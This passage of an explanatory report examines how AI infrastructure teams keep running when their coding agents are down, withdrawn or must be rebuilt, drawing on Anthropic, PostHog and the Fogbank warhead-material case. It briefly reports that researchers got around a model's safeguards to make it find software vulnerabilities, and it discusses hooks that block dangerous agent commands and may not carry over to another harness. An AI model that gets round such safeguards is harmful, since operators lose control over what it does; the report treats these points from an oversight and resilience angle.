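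Companies may also rely on such summaries when they describe their own compliance. All three state laws forbid large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, but exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The laws don't address whether it is reasonable to repeat an agent's summary that nobody has checked. In Illinois, the auditor's report must describe its methods and the nature of the information reviewed. Unless the company redacts that part, readers should be able to tell whether the auditor read the logs or an agent's account of them.

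## Running or rebuilding the system without the agents

A team can be without its agent for a few hours because of an outage. It can lose the model behind the agent because the maker replaces or withdraws it. It may also have to rebuild the system itself, with or without an agent's help. The instruction files, skills and memories survive in each case if somebody has kept copies, but they leave different work for people:

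| Loss | What the files still provide | What people must supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent, for some hours | Alarm rules, past lessons, known repairs | Queries, a diagnosis and the right commands, in a hurry |
| One model, for weeks or for good | Facts about the system that another model can read | A check of which instructions suit the new model |
| The system | Code, design documents, a history of failures | Matching settings and hardware, and a judgment of whether the new system behaves like the old one |

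### When Claude is down

At most companies, an agent outage coincides with one of the company's own incidents only by chance. If a team has 200 incidents a year and its agent is unavailable 1% of the time, it will handle about two of them without the agent. Palcuie's team at Anthropic is in a worse position because the incidents it handles are failures of Claude. QCon London's *Speaker* page for his talk describes his job as having to "fix Claude without Claude when it goes down."

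Many failures are partial. Claude could investigate the errors from Opus 4.5 on New Year's Eve, presumably because most requests still went through. The team would lose Claude's help only in the most severe outages, so its engineers get the least practice working without Claude in the incidents that affect the most users.

Palcuie said in March 2026 that since about January he had been turning to Claude before checking his monitoring dashboards. He can go back to the dashboards because he worked in reliability at Google before joining Anthropic. An engineer who started this year may have no earlier routine to go back to.

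Without Claude, an engineer has to run the checks one at a time, whereas Claude runs them in parallel. She breaks the errors down by region, cloud provider and type, and compares the traffic with last week's. She may also have to follow a failing request from the servers that receive it to the machines that run the model, through logs in different formats and on different clouds. Palcuie used to do this with a window open for each system.

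The files help her with what to look for. Palcuie's skill on the life of a request, for example, would be a good introduction for a person too. But instructions for an agent often leave out how to do something, because the agent can work that out. Two invented lines from an on-call file:

```
Error rate high: break it down by region and machine type.
Compare with the same hour last week.
```

Claude would write the queries within seconds, and Palcuie said it makes almost no mistakes in PromQL, a language for querying system measurements. An engineer who has left PromQL to Claude for a year may need ten minutes to get the first query right. A team could save her that time by storing a working query and a link to the graph next to each such instruction.

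Some of the team's arrangements would work without Claude. The team keeps a list of major changes across the company, which an engineer can compare with the time an incident began. Engineers on call also post their debugging steps in a shared channel as they work. Claude normally condenses the 200 or 400 messages from London's working day into a paragraph for the next shift, but people could read the messages themselves. They could not do this if an agent had done the debugging without posting its steps.

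The engineer still has to decide what is wrong and what to do about it, possibly with little practice from easier incidents.

A lab could reduce the risk by running an older model for its own staff on separate machines, or by paying for a competitor's model. Either model would help if the usual servers failed, but would be a poor solution if the lab had switched off its agents because it suspected them of causing the damage, since the replacement would start from the same memory files.

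### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 a US government order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after releasing them. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived on 12 June. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent it.

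Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, cutting off far more people than the order covered. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | On general release | Available to a few trusted partners for defensive security work |
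| 12 June | Suspended for all users | Suspended for all users |
| 26 June | Still suspended | Government approves its return to some US organizations |
| 1 July | Restored worldwide | Restored |

Anthropic didn't say whether its American employees could still use the models internally. If they could, the American engineers on an infrastructure team might have kept working with Mythos 5 while their foreign colleagues were barred from it.

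Few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working. The episode is therefore better evidence of how suddenly a model can disappear than of how much harm its loss does. An engineer who resigns usually has a few weeks to explain her work to colleagues, but a team that lost Fable 5 that evening had no chance to ask it to write down anything missing from its notes.

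Fable 5 also came back slightly changed. The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers could get around the model's safeguards and have it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique and acknowledged that the filter would also block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Opus 4.8, an older model, answers the blocked requests, so an engineer who went back to debugging with Fable 5 in July might have got some of her answers from Opus 4.8.

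A competitor's newest model might not have been available as a substitute either. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider what to do now to keep their businesses running. A sensible fallback for an infrastructure team is a model it has already tried on its own incidents, which could be an older model or one the company can run on its own machines.

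### Instructions that suit only one model

After a switch, the new model reads the old model's instructions. Some of them describe the system, while others compensate for the old model's weaknesses. An invented file might contain one of each:

```
Restart storage pool B last.
Never change more than one file at a time.
```

The line about pool B is useful to any model. The other line may date from when the agent lost track of larger changes. A better model that follows it will split the work awkwardly or leave the code broken between pieces.

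In *Read this before deleting your AGENTS.md*, the developer-tools company PostHog argues that instructions older models needed can make newer ones perform worse. PostHog says this is why Anthropic removed 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any of the customer's own. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, recommends deleting CLAUDE.md every six months. PostHog draws on its own experience and does not measure how much old instructions harm a new model.

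Deleting the file removes both kinds of line. A new agent can rediscover some of the facts from the code, but probably not that pool B has to restart last. PostHog more cautiously suggests deleting a line if you can't name the failure it prevents. This works while someone remembers the failure. If the engineer who learned about pool B has left, her colleagues may delete the line because they no longer know the reason for it.

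PostHog's other suggestion would help with this. When an agent makes a mistake, the engineer saves the prompt that caused it in a file of failures, then reruns the saved prompts whenever someone edits the instructions. PostHog tests its installation agent this way on a larger scale, using about 40 sample apps and a second agent to grade the results. A team could use the same prompts to compare models. If a new model handles a case correctly without the relevant instruction, the team can remove that instruction from the file the agent loads, but it should keep the fact elsewhere because engineers may need it too.

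A shared format makes the switch easier, since AGENTS.md is plain text that agents from different makers can read. In the repository for PostHog's website, CLAUDE.md is a link to AGENTS.md, so the two files can't contradict each other as they did at Dawarich.

Agents that use the format can still behave differently. Codex and Claude Code load files from subfolders at different times, so a rule can be in one agent's context window and missing from the other's. A hook that blocks a dangerous command in Claude Code does nothing in a harness that doesn't run it. Notes in Codex's built-in memory stay on one engineer's computer unless she copies them. Before relying on a substitute agent, a team would have to check that dangerous commands are still blocked and that everything important is in a shared file.

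### Fogbank

The best-known example of losing the system itself comes from nuclear weapons. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American warheads, began a program to refurbish the W76 and needed to make Fogbank again. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), says that NNSA had kept few records of how Fogbank was made in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The production plant was gone except for a pilot plant that could make small amounts for tests.

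NNSA recognized this as one of the program's highest risks. It planned to open a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practice in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, and NNSA dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. Its own review of an earlier warhead program had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

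In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million. Only $22 million of this went to solving the production problems. NNSA spent another $23 million on resuming work on the substitute and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant ready, including maintaining its technicians' skills.

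According to a 2009 article in a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal, quoted in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new plant made a purer material than the old one, and the warhead needed the impurity. NNSA had to change the process to make the new Fogbank as impure as the original. The records evidently didn't warn about this, probably because the original makers didn't know that the impurity mattered.

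The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blamed the delay on bad management rather than a loss of expertise. GAO's conclusion that NNSA might have avoided the delay by carrying out its own plan partly supports this view. But much of that plan consisted of time and equipment for relearning the process. Better management would have let NNSA relearn it sooner, but NNSA would still have had to relearn it. NNSA eventually succeeded, and in an account published by the Center, it called the new Fogbank at least as good as the original.

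In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that if weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a sense be "uninvented," and later designers would have to reinvent much of the craft. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their view that documents alone can't effectively pass on tacit knowledge.

An article in The Independent gives an example from the Manhattan Project. The physicists expected that it would be hard to produce the uranium or plutonium but not to turn it into a bomb. Eugene Wigner advised the physicist Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

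Fogbank fits a milder version of Naur's argument, that reviving a process without its original team is slow but possible. NNSA recovered the knowledge, but it took about eight years.

Better records would have helped. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026), the laboratory still uses the files of Rocky Flats, a closed plant that made thousands of plutonium cores for warheads and documented every process in detail. The laboratory estimates that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue all its documents. It recently launched a chatbot, Terrier, that searches more than two million of them, most of them written by people who have since left. Terrier makes the archive much easier to use, but researchers may come to depend on a language model to find what their predecessors wrote. The laboratory also still passes on tacit knowledge through mentoring.

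### Why software is easier to recover

The comparison with Fogbank fails in an important way, because a backup of a program is the program itself, whereas people could copy only descriptions of the old Fogbank process. If a lab has the code, the settings, the data and the same kind of machines, it can run the system again even if nobody understands it. Software is also much easier to test. An engineer can test a repaired alarm 50 times in an afternoon and watch it do its job, while NNSA had to certify a warhead without exploding one.

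Engineers have to rebuild a system, rather than just restore it, when something around the code has changed. The supplier may no longer sell the old chips, a library may exist only in a newer version, or an important setting may have been stored outside the repository. PostHog had a small-scale example of a setting stored elsewhere. Its AGENTS.md had an instruction for agents to send all changes through a merge queue, a service that combines changes one at a time. When the team paused the queue, the file was wrong for 21 hours. One engineer's change was stuck for ten hours, and another engineer lost 45 minutes finding out why. The queue's state was a setting on GitHub, so nothing in the code showed the problem, and copying the repository wouldn't have saved the setting.

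A rebuilt system can also lack a flaw that the old one depended on, like the new Fogbank. Suppose the machines in the old cluster started slowly, which gave the storage servers time to get ready. The team buys faster machines, and training jobs now fail at startup because they look for files before the storage is available, even though the code hasn't changed. The old run logs would show how long each machine took to start, but someone would have to suspect that the delay mattered.

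### How long it would take to read the code

Without agents or the original engineers, a team would have to learn the system from its code. If an engineer can read 200 to 400 lines an hour carefully enough to explain them afterwards, a repository of a million lines, about the size of the one Lopopolo's team built, would take 2,500 to 5,000 hours to read once. Few people can read this carefully all day. At 20 hours a week for 46 weeks a year, one engineer would need about 2.7 to 5.4 years.

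Five engineers sharing the work would finish in a fifth of the time, but only one of them would have read each part. To restore the ten-subsystem team's original coverage, with a different pair of engineers for each subsystem, each of the five would have to read 400,000 lines, which would take each person 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or between one and a little over two years at the same pace.

A team that wants to understand a fast-growing system from its code would also have to stop its agents from changing it, or at least slow them down a great deal. Lopopolo's repository reached a million lines in five months, an average of about 9,500 lines per working day. Reading only the new lines would have taken 24 to 48 hours each day, or three to six people working full time.

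These figures assume that every line needs the same attention and that one reading is enough. Readers can skim repetitive tests, but a few hundred lines that coordinate many machines might take a week. The figures also leave out the time needed to find information that isn't in the code.

Access to another model would change the estimate more than anything else. If the lab has lost only its usual agent, a substitute could describe the code's structure, answer questions and pick out the parts that matter. If those parts made up a tenth of the code, a person could read them in 250 to 500 hours. But the model might choose the wrong tenth, and the engineers wouldn't know what they had missed. They could check by reading 20 randomly chosen files from the rest of the code. If several were essential, they would know not to trust the selection.

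### A recovery exercise

No AI lab seems to have published the results of a recovery exercise with its agents switched off. A lab could begin with one important subsystem, such as checkpoint storage, and two engineers who know the company but didn't build that subsystem.

In the first part, someone recreates an old failure on a test copy of the system. The two engineers have the instruction files, skills and lessons but no agent. An observer records how long they take to find the true cause and which files they use. If they take three hours to solve a problem that an agent solved in ten minutes, the lab has learned how much an agent outage would slow its work. The lab may also find that a 600-line skill doesn't contain the one command they need.

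Next, the engineers bring in an agent from another maker and give it 20 problems whose correct solutions they know. The agent tries the problems with all the old instructions, with only the facts about the system, and with no instructions. If it does best with the facts alone, the engineers should separate those facts from their advice to the old model. They should also have the new agent try a command on the test copy that their hooks are supposed to block, to see whether anything stops it.

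In the last part, the rebuild, the engineers get empty machines and whatever copies the lab would still have after a fire. They can't log in to the old system, and for the first three days they can't ask the colleagues who run it. After that they can, and the observer writes down every question. The list of questions is probably the most valuable result, because each question identifies a fact missing from the files. The team can then add those facts, or make sure a second person learns whatever is hard to write down.

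The lab must decide in advance what counts as success. For the storage system, success might reasonably mean accepting checkpoints from a running job, coping with a full disk and restoring a month-old checkpoint that gives the same results as the original. The alarms should also stay silent during a deployment. Some differences will appear only under real work, so the old and new systems should run side by side for a few weeks. The lab can then discover something like the slow startup while it still has the old system for comparison.

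This takes two engineers only a week, but it is easy to put off while the agents are working well. NNSA had the same trouble with its pilot plant, a kind of recovery exercise for Fogbank. It stopped work there after 2003 and moved the money to higher-priority programs. When work resumed in 2004, staff discovered that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the material, and they adjusted the process. GAO found that NNSA still did less of this work than planned, and so missed chances to learn more before the new plant opened.
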